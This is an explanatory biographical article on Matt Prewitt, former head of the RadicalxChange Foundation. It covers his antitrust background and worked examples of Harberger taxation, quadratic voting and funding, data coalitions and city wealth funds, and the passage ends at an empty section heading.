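# Matt Prewitt: from antitrust law to the RadicalxChange Foundation

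## From antitrust litigation to RadicalxChange

Matt Prewitt is an American lawyer and writer who led the RadicalxChange Foundation, a nonprofit that designs and tests new rules for voting, property and data, until 2025. He came to it from antitrust law, the law against monopolization and against agreements between firms that restrict competition. He already worried that people with power or wealth find it easier to get more, and this concern runs through his later work. Many biographical pages still list him as the foundation's president, but RadicalxChange (2025) called him its "former Executive Director" on 15 October 2025, when it announced that Jess Scully, a former deputy lord mayor of Sydney, had taken the job.

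### Training and practice

Prewitt earned an economics degree from Brown University in 2008 and a law degree, cum laude, from the University of Michigan in 2013, according to a speaker's profile from Sutter Health, a Californian hospital network. He also clerked at the federal district court for the Southern District of New York. A law clerk in an American federal court is usually a lawyer a few years out of law school who researches points of law and drafts opinions for one judge.

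As a lawyer, Prewitt represented plaintiffs. RadicalxChange's *Matt Prewitt* page describes him as a former litigator of antitrust and consumer class actions. In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, which lets them pursue losses too small for anyone to sue over alone. If a cartel adds $5 to the price of something that two million people buy, the buyers together have a $10 million claim. The lawyers usually take their fee from the settlement or judgment and get nothing if they lose.

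Neither profile names his judge, his firm or his cases. Law360's *Matthew Prewitt (Brooklyn, CA)*, a docket listing, places a lawyer of that name at the firm Cuneo Gilbert, with cases from 2016 and 2017 against Macy's, the payments company Higher One and the grocery chain Trader Joe's. According to Law360's *Amy Joseph v. Trader Joes Company*, the Trader Joe's case was one of a group of class actions over underfilled cans of tuna, a clear example of a small loss shared by many buyers. Chambers and Partners' *Cuneo Gilbert Flannery & LaDuca, LLP* describes a plaintiff-side firm known for class actions over anticompetitive behavior. This is probably the same man, since the years and the kind of work fit, but the match rests on a name. *Matthew F. Prewitt* profiles a different person, a trial lawyer at ArentFox Schiff who specializes in trade secrets.

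### Compounding power

Prewitt told the journalist Ashley Hopkinson in January 2024 that his litigation cases got him interested in power and in how technology and economic structures concentrate it (Hopkinson 2024, *Conversation with Matt Prewitt*). He saw antitrust as one of the more interesting devices a society has for undoing such concentrations, but thought it often works poorly and misses a great deal. That led him to what he calls institutional design, meaning the basic rules of ownership and voting, and whether those rules push a society toward extreme concentration even when everyone obeys them.

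Antitrust law leaves gaps because a plaintiff has to point to a violation. Someone who grows rich by buying land beside a future railway station, or by inheriting it, has not monopolized a market or conspired with competitors. A lawsuit also deals with one set of defendants at a time, generally after the damage is done. Prewitt told Hopkinson that people who leave the system alone will always be "three steps behind the problem", though he acknowledged that someone who houses the homeless might be doing more important work than he was.

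Prewitt says the underlying problem is that power begets power, and that this process compounds exponentially. He calls it "the problem of problems".

As stated, the argument is missing a premise, because compounding concentrates wealth only if larger fortunes grow faster than smaller ones. If one person has $100,000 and another has $1 million, and both fortunes grow at 5% a year, after thirty years they have about $432,000 and $4.3 million. The gap in dollars has more than quadrupled, but the richer person still has ten times as much and the same share of the total. If the larger fortune instead grows at 7% and the smaller at 4%, the ratio after thirty years is more than twenty-three to one. Prewitt offers one reason why size might improve the rate of return in the same interview, where he argues that the best-resourced actors can learn more about everyone else and so gain more control over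 them. An antitrust lawyer could supply others, such as a dominant firm's ability to buy up rivals with its monopoly profits. Whether such advantages outweigh the forces that break fortunes up (competition, taxes, division among heirs, bad luck) is a factual question, and he did not go into it with Hopkinson.

### Weyl, Posner and property as monopoly

E. Glen Weyl and Eric Posner had turned a similar worry into a program. Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, had also worked in antitrust, as a summer intern at the Justice Department, according to CoinDesk's profile of him, *The Changemaker* (2020). As a young professor at the University of Chicago, he pitched a new way of voting to Posner, a law professor there, and they began to work together. Their 2018 book *Radical Markets* proposed, among other things, replacing private property with a permanent auction, letting people cast extra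 votes on the questions they care about most, and paying people for their data.

The chapter on property began in Brazil, where Weyl saw slums on some of the finest hillsides in the country and wondered why land was so badly allocated. He and Posner worked out the legal and economic case in a draft article. *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016) opens with an argument that any antitrust lawyer would recognize. An owner is the only seller of the thing she owns, so she holds out for a high price, as a monopolist does. Suppose she would accept $300,000 for her house but guesses that somebody might pay $400,000, so she asks $380,000. A buyer who would have paid $350,000 walks away, though a sale could have left both of them better off. A railway that needs forty adjoining plots faces this problem with every owner, and the last one to sign can demand a large part of what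 the whole line is worth.

Common ownership would remove the monopoly. On Posner and Weyl's reading, the auctions that the economist William Vickrey described in 1961 could let a government lease each resource to whoever valued it most. But a tenant who must hand back the land has little reason to invest in improvements such as draining a field. Private property encourages such investment, though it leaves too many resources with owners who value them less than others do.

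Posner and Weyl wanted a middle ground between private and common ownership, and found it in a tax that the economist Arnold Harberger had suggested in 1965 to raise revenue in Latin America. Under a Harberger tax, the owner declares what her property is worth and pays tax on that figure. Anyone who offers the declared amount may then buy the property, even if she doesn't want to sell. Posner and Weyl write that she holds a "right to exclude anyone who does not pay the self-assessed price", and they call this partial ownership.

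The mechanism depends on the tax rate. For example, an owner might be equally happy with her house or with $300,000, in a market where the annual turnover rate and the tax rate are both 10%. If she declares $310,000, she pays an extra $1,000 a year in tax for a one-in-ten chance each year of collecting an extra $10,000, which is worth $1,000 on average, so she gains nothing by overstating. If she declares $290,000, she saves $1,000 a year in tax but loses an average of $1,000 a year from the chance of selling for too little, so she gains nothing by understating either.

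Let V be what the house is worth to her, p the price she declares, t the tax rate, and q(p) the yearly chance that somebody will pay p. Her expected yearly gain is q(p) × (p − V) − t × p. Now set t equal to q(V), the turnover rate at the honest price. If she declares more than V, fewer buyers come forward, and the expected gain from a sale no longer covers the tax on the extra amount. If she declares less, she is more likely to lose the house for less than it is worth to her. Her best declaration is therefore V. With a tax of only 5%, the extra $10,000 would cost her $500 and bring in about $1,000 on average, so she would overstate, though by less than with no tax.

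A tax rate equal to the turnover rate moves property to the people who value it most, but it also removes much of the owner's reason to improve it, the same problem that made common ownership fail. If the owner spends $10,000 on a new roof that makes the house worth $10,000 more, both to her and to any buyer, an honest declaration costs her another $1,000 a year in tax. Each year she has a one-in-ten chance of getting the $10,000 back in a sale, so the tax cancels out the roof's expected resale value and leaves her only the use of it while she lives there.

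Posner and Weyl therefore settle for a compromise, with a higher tax where buyers and sellers know little about each other's valuations, since bargaining goes worst there, and a lower one where value depends on investments that outsiders cannot easily observe. Weyl gave CoinDesk a general figure of 7%. At that rate, an owner who would not sell a $300,000 home for less than $360,000 would owe $25,200 a year. Declaring $1 million for safety would cost $70,000. These are large bills for keeping one's own home, and the plan's appeal to people of ordinary means depends heavily on how the revenue is spent. Weyl would spend it on public goods and social welfare.

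### "Reimagining Property"

In 2018 Prewitt published an essay on this tax, "Reimagining Property: A Philosophical Look at Harberger Taxation". The economist Tyler Cowen quoted it at length and responded on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *What is land for Georgist purposes?* The essay starts from Posner and Weyl's compromise over rates, which would set each asset's tax rate at a percentage of its turnover rate. The percentage would depend on the asset's investment elasticity, meaning how readily its value rises when someone puts money or work into it. Prewitt traces the differences between assets to a difference between two kinds of capital.

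He defines artificial capital as "value that emerges in response to incentives", meaning that people made it because they expected to gain from it. Natural capital is value that people find, such as an ocean, a mountain or a nickel deposit. If it were possible to separate the two, the right taxes would be obvious. Natural capital should bear a Harberger tax near the turnover rate, because there is no investment to discourage and the only aim is to get the thing to whoever can use it best. Artificial capital should bear a tax near zero, or people will stop making it.

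Almost every asset is a mixture. In a $500,000 house, for example, the land might be worth $300,000 and the building $200,000. With turnover at 10%, the ideal tax is $30,000 on the land and nothing on the building, or 6% of the total. But the owner declares a single value for the whole property, so if she adds an extension worth $50,000, a flat 6% tax charges her $3,000 a year for value she created. Changing the rate can't fix this. The land and building have to be valued separately, which requires someone other than the owner to do some of the valuing.

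Prewitt then makes his original argument, that artificial capital turns into natural capital as it ages. He compares a boat finished yesterday with the Parthenon. The person who built the boat did so for what it would bring, and can and should be rewarded. The people who built the Parthenon have been dead for over two thousand years and can't be paid, so we find the temple in our surroundings much as we find a mountain. Whoever holds it should have a reason to keep it in repair but no reward for its existence, and the profits should be spread widely. According to Cowen's summary, Prewitt thinks the same change happens when an asset changes owners many times.

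Efficiency can justify a low tax on boats, since boatbuilders respond to pay, and a high one on ancient temples, since their builders are dead, but it does not determine who should receive the money. A government could tax all the natural capital in the country and return the revenue to the present owners in fixed sums that did not depend on what they declared. Owners would still have the same incentives to declare honestly and to sell, and the distribution of wealth would stay roughly the same. Prewitt's conclusion therefore requires a claim about justice, that nobody alive has earned the value of the Parthenon and so nobody in particular should keep it.

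That claim is plausible for the Parthenon but harder to apply to someone who bought a building last year. Suppose an old building brings in $50,000 a year and investors expect a 5% return, so it sells for $1 million. If the government then introduces a 10% Harberger tax, the price falls to about $333,000, because the next buyer needs 15% to cover both the return and the tax. Someone who bought just before the change loses two-thirds of what she paid. She didn't create the building, but she paid for it, possibly from her wages. A phased introduction or compensation might meet this objection, but would postpone the redistribution Prewitt wants.

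Cowen pointed out that patents and copyrights already expire, and read Prewitt's essay as proposing a similar decay for rights in physical things. After enough time a building becomes "Georgist land", a reference to Henry George, the nineteenth-century American economist who wanted to tax away the value of land. Cowen then suggested that perhaps we have the opposite problem and reward excellence too little. If a structure has lasted for centuries, its survival may be a sign of quality, and perhaps it should get a subsidy. Such buildings are hard to replace once lost. The Parthenon itself suffers from air pollution, and he thought it arguably deserved more money for its protection, for its own sake or for Greek tourism.

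The objection about the Parthenon is weaker than it first appears. Governments pay to protect wetlands and forests, which are clearly natural capital, and Prewitt had already granted that the holder needs an incentive for upkeep. A government could likewise subsidize the repair of a temple and still spread its profits widely. The point about excellence is stronger, because a builder who knows that her work will one day count as natural capital might build less well. But distant income matters little to people building now. At a 5% discount rate, the income from an everlasting building after its fiftieth year makes up under 9% of its value on the day it opens, and the income after its hundredth year less than 1%. A society could therefore take all the profit from hundred-year-old buildings and barely reduce the rewards of today's builders. Prewitt's other criterion, the number of times an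 asset has changed hands, is much riskier. A new office block might have three owners in five years, and if each sale moved it closer to the higher rate, buyers would pay the developer less from the start.

Cowen's reply exposes a weakness in the essay, though not quite the one he aimed at. Upkeep is an investment, and under a tax near the turnover rate, an owner who puts a new roof on an old temple recovers none of the cost on resale, just like the owner who puts a new roof on the house. Prewitt wants the owners of old things to have a reason to maintain them, but he also wants to tax those things at the rate that does most to remove that reason. Owners would need another incentive, which a subsidy for repairs would provide. The forced sale adds to the problem, because a buyer who pays the declared price could demolish the building, and that price reflects only what the building is worth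 to an owner, not its value to everyone else. Ordinary private ownership has the same defect, which is why cities have preservation laws, and they would need those laws at least as much under a Harberger tax.

Prewitt later came back to land, in the August 2022 essay on cities that appears on Noema's *Matt Prewitt* page.

### Into the circle

Weyl founded RadicalxChange in 2018, after the book, according to the foundation's *Participatory governance for the age of AI*. Many of his early readers came from cryptocurrency, which surprised him because, by his own account, he had been "really negative" about it. In 2017 Zooko Wilcox, a well-known figure in cryptocurrency, tweeted about a later version of the property article. Then Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain network Ethereum, mentioned it too. Weyl sent Buterin an advance copy of *Radical Markets* and remembers the emailed reply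 as 25 pages long. Buterin later joined the foundation's board.

The attraction makes sense because a blockchain can do some of what a Harberger tax requires. Posner and Weyl had conceded that the necessary legal and technical machinery, including a register of declared values and a way to make owners sell, did not exist. A blockchain is a shared record that no single party controls, and programs running on it can carry out a sale automatically. Blockchain developers can also try a new property rule on digital goods without asking a legislature. Buterin told CoinDesk that libertarians and socialists had mixed in the crypto world since its early years, and that Weyl's ideas looked like a way to use the energy of both.

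The foundation's page also calls Prewitt a blockchain industry advisor, though it names no clients. When CoinDesk's *The RadicalxChange Movement's Crypto-Cypherpunk Appeal* reported on the foundation's first conference, it identified him as an advisor to the cryptocurrency investment firm Amentum. He told the reporter that the connection between the two movements was "obvious in my mind" and spoke of his own interest in Ethereum. Amentum had started as a hedge fund. According to CoinDesk's *Diverse Team, Diverse Portfolio*, its four general partners, who did not include Prewitt, set out to raise $10 million and begin investing at the start of 2018. They planned to put about 70% into freely traded cryptocurrencies and the rest into new coin offerings and blockchain launches. Prewitt was still connected to the firm when Owocki (2022) introduced him in a July podcast episode, *Collective Decision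 Making with Matt Prewitt*, as president of RadicalxChange and a research partner at Amentum.

Prewitt also shared Weyl's interest in data. MyData's *Matt Prewitt* page, from a 2023 conference, dates his research on regulating the data economy to 2018. CoinDesk's profile lists him among the organizers of the RadicalxChange conference, along with Weyl, Buterin and Jennifer Lyn Morone, an artist who had turned herself into a corporation to make a point about who profits from personal data. CoinDesk did not report how he and Weyl met, though his essay on Weyl's property tax or the crypto connection may have played a part.

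The conference took place in Detroit from 22 to 24 March 2019 and drew 400 people. On the last day, Prewitt led a session on Tolstoy's *What Is Art?*, according to RadicalxChange's *2019 conference* page. Tolstoy wrote the book, which is about art, class and economics, late in life, when he was also an ardent follower of Henry George. In a press release of 2 April, RadicalxChange (2019) listed among the event's main announcements that Weyl had named Morone and Prewitt as the foundation's new co-directors. By May 2020 Morone was its chief executive and Prewitt its president.

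## Leading the RadicalxChange Foundation until 2025

Prewitt became president between late March 2019, when Weyl made him co-director, and May 2020. The foundation's tax return for 2019, on the nonprofit data site Siviq, lists him as president and Morone as chief executive. So he probably took the title that year, though nonprofits fill in the form after the year ends.

RadicalxChange, a charity with its legal home in New York, was tiny when Prewitt took over. He and Morone were its only employees in 2019, and each was paid $46,250. The unpaid directors were Weyl, Buterin, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, the political theorist Danielle Allen and the competition economist Cristina Caffarra. The foundation spent $712,105 that year, more than half of it on a production company, and held conferences in Detroit and Berlin.

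As president of a small organization, Prewitt also kept the books and reviewed the tax returns, and by 2020 he was treasurer as well, according to Siviq. He led RadicalxChange's research on shared control of information and also wrote. Project Liberty's *Matthew Prewitt*, a speaker's profile from November 2024, describes his work as exploring new forms of ownership and decision-making with communities, governments, scholars and cultural leaders. His colleagues over the years included Alex Randaccio, who ran the technical side, and two chief operating officers, Paula Berman and, by 2024, Jack Henderson. Morone was no longer an officer by then.

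### Convenings and projects

Prewitt told Hopkinson that the foundation brings people together through convenings and projects. Participants in a convening need to agree only that there is a question. The organizers deliberately invite people who will disagree, and he counts the event a success if it changes the thinking of someone who does important work. A project needs a smaller group with a deeper shared vision that tries out a new institution so that others can see whether it works.

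The 2023 conference brought together about 120 artists, academics, technologists and civic leaders to discuss how art and culture might change ownership, according to Cause IQ's *Radicalxchange Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's filings. The conference cost $30,000, compared with $125,000 for work on shared ownership of art, according to Granted AI, a grants database.

The foundation grew, though unevenly, and the title on its tax returns changed.

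| Year | Prewitt's title in the filing | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | President | $840,212 | $712,105 |
| 2020 | President and treasurer | $453,211 | $383,553 |
| 2023 | Executive director | $1,562,288 | $1,784,657 |
| 2024 | Executive director | $1,855,255 | $2,358,080 |

Much of the foundation's later money went to other people's work. In 2023 it granted $645,391 to the Collective Intelligence Project, which tests ways for the public to help govern new technology. Some donors had given for that purpose, including the Ford Foundation, which approved $100,000 for the project that June. In 2024, according to Siviq, RadicalxChange made $1,029,000 in grants and paid a film company $350,000 towards a documentary about Tang. Together these made up nearly three-fifths of its spending, so Prewitt had less for his own experiments than the budget suggests.

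### Quadratic voting

The foundation is best known for promoting two rules, one for voting and one for distributing money. In quadratic voting, each voter gets a budget of credits to spread over several questions, and casting n votes on one question takes n² credits. With 100 credits, a voter can cast 9 votes on the question she cares about most, 4 on a second and 1 on a third, which uses 81 + 16 + 1 = 98 credits. If she puts all 100 credits on one question, she gets only 10 votes, whereas she could cast one vote on each of a hundred questions with the same credits.

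The cost is squared so that each extra vote on a question costs more than the last. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5 and the nth 2n − 1. A sensible voter stops when the next vote would cost more than it is worth to her, so if she cares three times as much about one question as another, she casts roughly three times as many votes on it. If every vote cost one credit, she would spend her whole budget on the question she cared about most.

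A minority that cares a lot can therefore win. Suppose 60 people mildly favor a proposal and cast one vote each, while 40 strongly oppose it and spend 4 credits each on two votes. The proposal would pass an ordinary vote by 60 to 40, but here it fails by 80 to 60. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* (Erichsen and Prewitt, 2021) presented the method as a remedy for both the tyranny of the majority and control by factions.

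The credits measure only how much a voter cares about one question compared with the others on the ballot. A voter who barely cares about any of the questions has the same 100 credits as someone whose livelihood depends on the result.

### Five years in Colorado

Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives have more spending bills each spring than money to pay for them. In 2018 they gave each member 15 votes for 15 bills. Representative Chris Hansen called the result a "big blob" of bills with about the same support, according to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*. The next year they tried quadratic voting on bills competing for $40 million, as The Colorado Sun reported. They got a ranked list that also showed how much support fell from one bill to the next.

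RadicalxChange worked on that first poll with another nonprofit, the Democracy Earth Foundation. Over the following years it advised officials on when the method was suitable, ran practice exercises and built a web app that gave each legislator a private link to the ballot. By 2021 the Senate Democrats were holding their own poll, and the two caucuses had more than 80 bills to consider and $50 million to spend. Senate Republicans joined in 2022, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*. Leaders used the nonbinding results to decide which bills to bring to a vote and which to abandon, as RadicalxChange's *QV Polling Method Gains Steam in Colorado State Legislature* explains. They sometimes overrode a low ranking for something they considered critical.

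Colorado's executive branch began using quadratic voting in June 2020, with spreadsheet templates from the foundation. Officials practiced by voting on their favorite Colorado sports teams, then argued for their priorities for the coming year and voted on those. A taskforce of ten public and private agencies later held a quadratic vote on 19 behavioral health proposals. One proposal, to create a new state agency, received strong support, and the governor endorsed it. His office did not adopt the results of some other polls, which disappointed some participants.

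This is decent evidence that busy politicians can use quadratic voting and will come back to it, although most of it comes from the foundation and from the people who chose the method. It is much weaker evidence on whether the squaring matters. The 2018 rule gave members little room to show which bills they wanted most, so almost any rule that let them do so might have separated the bills more clearly, such as ranking them or dividing 100 points among them without squaring. Colorado did not compare quadratic voting with these simpler methods.

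In January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that the polls violated Colorado's open-meetings law and ordered the legislature to stop holding them in that form. The plaintiffs had objected to the concealment and deletion of individual members' votes, not to how the votes were counted. House Democrats nevertheless switched to a different process that spring, according to Goodland in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*.

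### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding applies a similar idea to donations. Prewitt explained it to Hopkinson as a redesign of the matching funds that public radio stations use, where a large donor promises to add $2 for every $1 that listeners give. Quadratic funding bases the match on the number of donors as well as the amount they give.

A project's total is the sum of the square roots of its gifts, squared. A hundred gifts of $1 give (100 × 1)² = $10,000, four gifts of $25 give (4 × 5)² = $400, and one gift of $100 gives $100. Each project raised $100 from the public, so the matching fund would owe them the remaining $9,900, $300 and $0. If the fund holds only $5,100, half of the $10,200 it owes, it pays half of each amount: $4,950, $150 and $0.

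The formula addresses an old problem with public goods, where each donor pays the full cost of her gift but gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose every extra dollar spent on a piece of free software gives a hundred people one cent of benefit each. The benefits add up to a dollar, so the dollar is worth spending, but nobody would give a dollar to get back a cent. Under quadratic funding, if each of the hundred has already given $1, another cent from any one of them raises the project's total by about $1. She pays a cent and gets a cent's worth of benefit, so her interest lines up with the group's. This works exactly only while the matching fund can pay in full, and when it runs short, the incentive shrinks along with the match.

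Prewitt's main example was Gitcoin, a company that runs quadratic funding rounds in which software developers support open-source projects they think are good for their community. Gitcoin ran these rounds itself, while the foundation developed and promoted the idea and gave the company a place to present its work. According to RadicalxChange, Gitcoin was one of three winners of the project showcase at the Detroit conference. RadicalxChange's *Direct Democracy in the Quadratic Rockies* (2021) reports that people in Colorado had also tried quadratic funding.

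### Collusion and fake donors

Both rules favor larger groups, so one person can gain by posing as many. A donor who gives $100 to her own project gets no match. If she instead gives $1 from each of a hundred accounts, she is owed $9,900 of other people's money and gets her own $100 back.

Real people can cheat too, by coordinating. If two voters with 100 credits each care about different questions, each can cast 10 votes on her own question. If they instead agree to cast 7 votes each on both questions, each spends 49 + 49 = 98 credits, and both questions get 14 votes, 40% more than before. An organized faction can keep such a bargain, so the claim that quadratic voting weakens factions is hard to accept without some further protection.

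Colorado's legislators could trade votes, though they could not invent extra members. Keeping the polls secret gave some protection, because neither side of a deal could check that the other had kept it. A public ballot would answer the objection about open meetings but make these deals easier to enforce.

In 2022 RadicalxChange acknowledged the problem in an announcement called *A New Chapter for RadicalxChange*. The original rules, it conceded, saw only "atomized and purely self-interested individuals", when in reality coworkers and members of the same community already coordinate. It proposed giving people digital tokens that they could not transfer, each recording membership of a group. Donors who held the same token would get a smaller match when they supported the same thing. For example, ten strangers who give $10 each produce a total of $1,000. If the rule treated ten coworkers as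 a single donor, the same gifts would produce $100 and no match at all, and a milder discount would land somewhere in between. (The announcement also renamed the two rules plural voting and plural funding, which is why some of the foundation's later pages use those terms.)

The discount works well against the ordinary clustering of people who know each other, provided their memberships are on record, but poorly against deliberate fraud, because cheaters will avoid holding a token that links them. For fake accounts, the foundation envisioned an identity system that would prove each account belonged to a different real person, and much of its reply depends on whether anyone can build one. The discount also has a drawback, because ten coworkers who each decided independently that a project was worth supporting would lose part of their match too.

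### Prewitt on the foundation's limits

Prewitt told Hopkinson that the foundation's biggest challenge was that its work is hard to understand in two minutes, and he called quadratic voting "a little bit annoyingly abstruse". The work also doesn't belong to any political camp. Listeners who take it for a progressive project soon hear something that doesn't fit, and he can describe it in terms that make sense to supporters of free markets, but not completely.

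He also said that the foundation lacked the capacity to help the people in most immediate need. It worked through other organizations, and he thought that community land trusts, unions, mutual-aid networks and groups that run local currencies had the most to gain from its ideas but had hardly used them. He hoped that would change within five or ten years.

Prewitt really wanted a demonstration too big to ignore, such as an alternative system of land ownership or a currency backed by a few billion dollars. He argued that people who saw it working better than the present system would come to see the present one as morally indefensible. But one billion dollars is more than 400 times what the foundation spent in 2024. It could afford polls, software and conferences, which he defended partly because they make people notice voting rules they had taken for granted. He believed this would do good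 in the long run, in an "insanely immeasurable way". That may be true, but skeptics have no reason to change their minds because of a benefit that nobody can measure.

### The handover

RadicalxChange's *Welcoming Jess Scully* (2025), a newsletter of 30 September, introduced Scully as the new executive director and called her arrival an "expansion of our leadership team". It still listed Prewitt as president and said he would attend a joint conference with Northeastern University's Roux Institute and the law firm Bernstein Shur in Portland, Maine, on 30 and 31 October. By 15 October, RadicalxChange was calling him its former executive director. It praised his groundwork and thanked the board, chaired by Christopher Kulendran Thomas, for helping to persuade Scully to join.

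"Executive director" and "president" were probably two titles for the same job. The foundation's tax returns listed Prewitt as executive director starting with the 2023 return, while conference biographies still described him as president. The October announcement therefore establishes that he had stopped running the foundation, but not whether he kept the title of president for a while afterwards. The foundation's team page now lists Scully first, followed by Henderson and Berman.

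Neither announcement gives the date he stepped down, a reason or his next job. *Read and watch*, RadicalxChange's index of its publications since 2018, lists no title from 2025 or 2026 announcing his departure. Neither announcement mentions money, though the foundation spent $502,825 more than it took in during 2024 and its net assets fell by about half, to $476,881.

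## Essays and interviews on data, land, progress and AI

Noema magazine published Prewitt's three longest essays, on data (23 February 2021), city land (2 August 2022) and technological progress (November 2025). He also wrote for the foundation's blog and hosted its podcast, RadicalxChange(s). The foundation's magazine, Combinations, released *Good Enough Ancestor*, the short documentary about Audrey Tang.

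### Data that nobody can own

Prewitt's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* is written as if from 2022, a year after legislatures passed a law creating data coalitions. These are independent bodies with a legal duty to act in their members' interests. A large company has to negotiate with a coalition before it can use data about the coalition's members. Some coalitions guard their members' privacy, some make data available for research and some sell it. Members vote on what their coalition does, and those who dislike the result can switch to another.

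Besides medical records and copyrighted work, the law covers "data exhaust", the data people leave behind as they move around and use services. In Prewitt's example, someone walks past a CVS pharmacy on a Saturday afternoon, and a sensor records that an unidentified person went by. The walker's coalition, together with others, negotiates how CVS may use that fact.

Prewitt rejects the simpler idea of giving each person ownership of their own data. A person shares some of their genes with their cousins, and their Gmail inbox is full of other people's messages. Companies want one person's data mainly because it helps them predict what other people will do, so that person's decision to sell affects many who had no say.

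In his 2025 essay, Prewitt compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose a genetic-testing company offers each of ten relatives $50 for a DNA sample, and every sample sold costs each of the ten $10 in lost privacy. Selling makes a relative $40 better off whatever the others do, so all ten sell, and each gains $50 but loses $100 in privacy. If they had decided together, they would have refused or demanded more than $100 each.

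Prewitt also rejects open data, which anyone may use for free, because the companies with the fastest computers would benefit most. He compares them to early printers, who could flood the market with a popular text and leave its writer with nothing. Copyright eventually gave writers some protection, and he thinks data also needs a new kind of legal protection, though one that gives rights to groups.

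The CVS example is harder than it looks. CVS doesn't know who walked past, so it can't tell which coalition to call. If it identified everyone, it would learn more about them than it does now. If all the coalitions bargained jointly over all passers-by, it would hardly matter which one a person joined.

### Why a company would bargain

Prewitt argues that the law must make coalitions "necessary counterparties", because otherwise technology companies would bypass them and buy from whoever charges least. He also says that regulators must keep coalitions independent of the companies they bargain with, and that people must be able to temporarily transfer their existing rights under European and Californian privacy law to a coalition.

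A coalition's main bargaining tool is then a kind of strike. If it can't agree terms with Slack, the workplace messaging service, its members can't use Slack. A strike by a small coalition, say 2% of Slack's users, would hurt its members more than the company, because their colleagues would still be using Slack. A coalition with half the users could get almost any terms it wanted, but it would itself be the sort of concentrated power that Prewitt worries about. He relies on voting and the right to leave to keep it accountable.

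Prewitt had already helped to draft a law of this kind, the Data Freedom Act. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, credits the initial draft to him, Weyl and others. RadicalxChange released the proposal in 2020 as a framework under which coalitions would settle disputes, audit accounts and share profits among themselves. *The Data Freedom Act* describes data as a form of digital labor for which companies should pay. This fits awkwardly with the Noema essay, because a wage requires an estimate of each worker's contribution, and Prewitt thinks the value comes from combining everyone's data. Equal payments to all members would avoid the problem, but they would be more like a dividend than a wage.

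### Coalitions without a law

By June 2023, Prewitt and his colleague Jack Henderson accepted that data coalitions had "struggled to gain momentum" without legislation, and that they couldn't assume legislation would arrive soon. They therefore asked in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* (2023) what a coalition could do without the state.

A coalition's first problem is that any member who can read a record can copy it. Henderson and Prewitt propose making the copy hard to believe. To tell a member, Alice, that X is true, the coalition sends her a cryptographic proof of the statement "Either X is true, or I am Alice." Alice knows she didn't make the proof, so she knows X is true. If she passes it to Bob, he learns nothing about X, because Alice could have made the proof even if X were false. Bob needs a proof made for him, which only the coalition can issue. The method fails if Bob can check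 X some other way.

The second problem is how to let outsiders use the data without seeing it. Charlie, who wants to train an AI model, can send the model to a computer that the coalition controls. There the model runs approved calculations on encrypted data and returns an answer. The coalition can add random noise to the answer so that nobody can reconstruct the original records from it.

To decide whether the coalition should answer a question, Henderson and Prewitt add an escrow agent, a neutral third party that sees both sides' secrets. In their example, Charlie asks where to go on a Saturday night in Chicago. He loves sugary soda and doesn't want anyone to know. The best answer is a place called Sweet Tooth, but the data belongs to a coalition that supports only healthy eating. The coalition loses control of the answer if Charlie sees it before the coalition agrees to release it, but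 the coalition can guess his secret if it sees his question alongside the answer. The escrow agent therefore looks at both the question and the answer and decides whether to release the answer.

The escrow agent would be very powerful because it would know things that neither a company nor a coalition knew. Prewitt later told Hopkinson that well-resourced actors gain control by learning more about everyone else. He and Henderson would require the agent to keep a tamper-proof log that regulators or other agents could audit, and to let people appeal its decisions, though the public would then have to trust the auditors.

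These tools give companies a reason to bargain voluntarily, but only over data they don't already have. Henderson and Prewitt's best example is breast cancer. The largest collections of mammograms available to researchers hold 3 to 5 million images, while hospitals and laboratories hold billions, kept private to protect patients. A coalition of hospitals would have data that AI developers want and can't easily get elsewhere. CVS, by contrast, collects its own footfall data and doesn't need to ask anyone for it, so the original scenario still depends on a law.

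### City land as shared wealth

In *How To Harness Cities’ Hidden Public Wealth*, Prewitt and Joel Rogers, who teaches law and sociology at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, point out that many American cities don't know what their property is worth. In 2014 Boston's accounts showed $4.6 billion of liabilities against $3.8 billion of assets, including $1.4 billion of real estate. The real estate turned out to be worth $55 billion. Pittsburgh spent two weeks and $20,000 reassessing its property and found that it had undervalued it by a factor of nearly 70.

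They propose that a city list its property, leave out parks and anything else in public use, and transfer the rest to an urban wealth fund. The fund would keep the land and sell licenses to use it. Every six or twelve months, each license would go to auction, and the winner would pay the previous holder. Between auctions, the holder would pay the fund a regular fee, calculated as a percentage of the license's last price. This is a Harberger tax in which an auction sets the value instead of the owner. The fund could spend the fees on more land, on public goods that residents choose democratically, or on equal cash payments to every resident.

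The fee rate determines how much of the land's value the public gets. If investors expect a 5% return, a plot that earns $50,000 a year would sell outright for $1 million. A 5% annual fee lowers the price, as any Harberger tax does, so the license sells for $500,000 and the fund collects $25,000 a year. If the neighborhood improves and the plot earns $100,000 a year, the license's price rises to $1 million. The fee doubles, but the holder also gains $500,000 that she did nothing to earn. A 15% fee would give the public three-quarters of the income instead of half, but it would also discourage her from building. A fee low enough to leave people willing to invest would only reduce speculative rents, although Prewitt and Rogers write that such tools can "eliminate speculative rents".

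The bigger difficulty is how the fund grows. Prewitt and Rogers expect it to buy private land over time, and say its purchases would please homeowners by pushing up prices. They also promise affordable housing and say that setting up the fund would leave nobody worse off financially. But first-time buyers lose when prices rise. The fund also gains little from buying land at the full market price, because that price already includes the land's expected future income. If the fund borrows $1 million at 5% to buy a plot that earns $50,000 a year, it has nothing left over for residents. Henry George's land tax avoided this problem by taking the income without buying the land, and landowners fought it for that reason.

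The land a city already owns is a much better starting point. If Boston put a tenth of its $55 billion into a fund and earned 5%, it would have $275 million a year, or about $400 for each of its roughly 675,000 residents. That would be worth having, but it is far less than the dividend Prewitt and Rogers imagine from a fund that owned all the land in a city. Their dividend might cover most of a typical resident's housing costs.

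### Monopoly and progress

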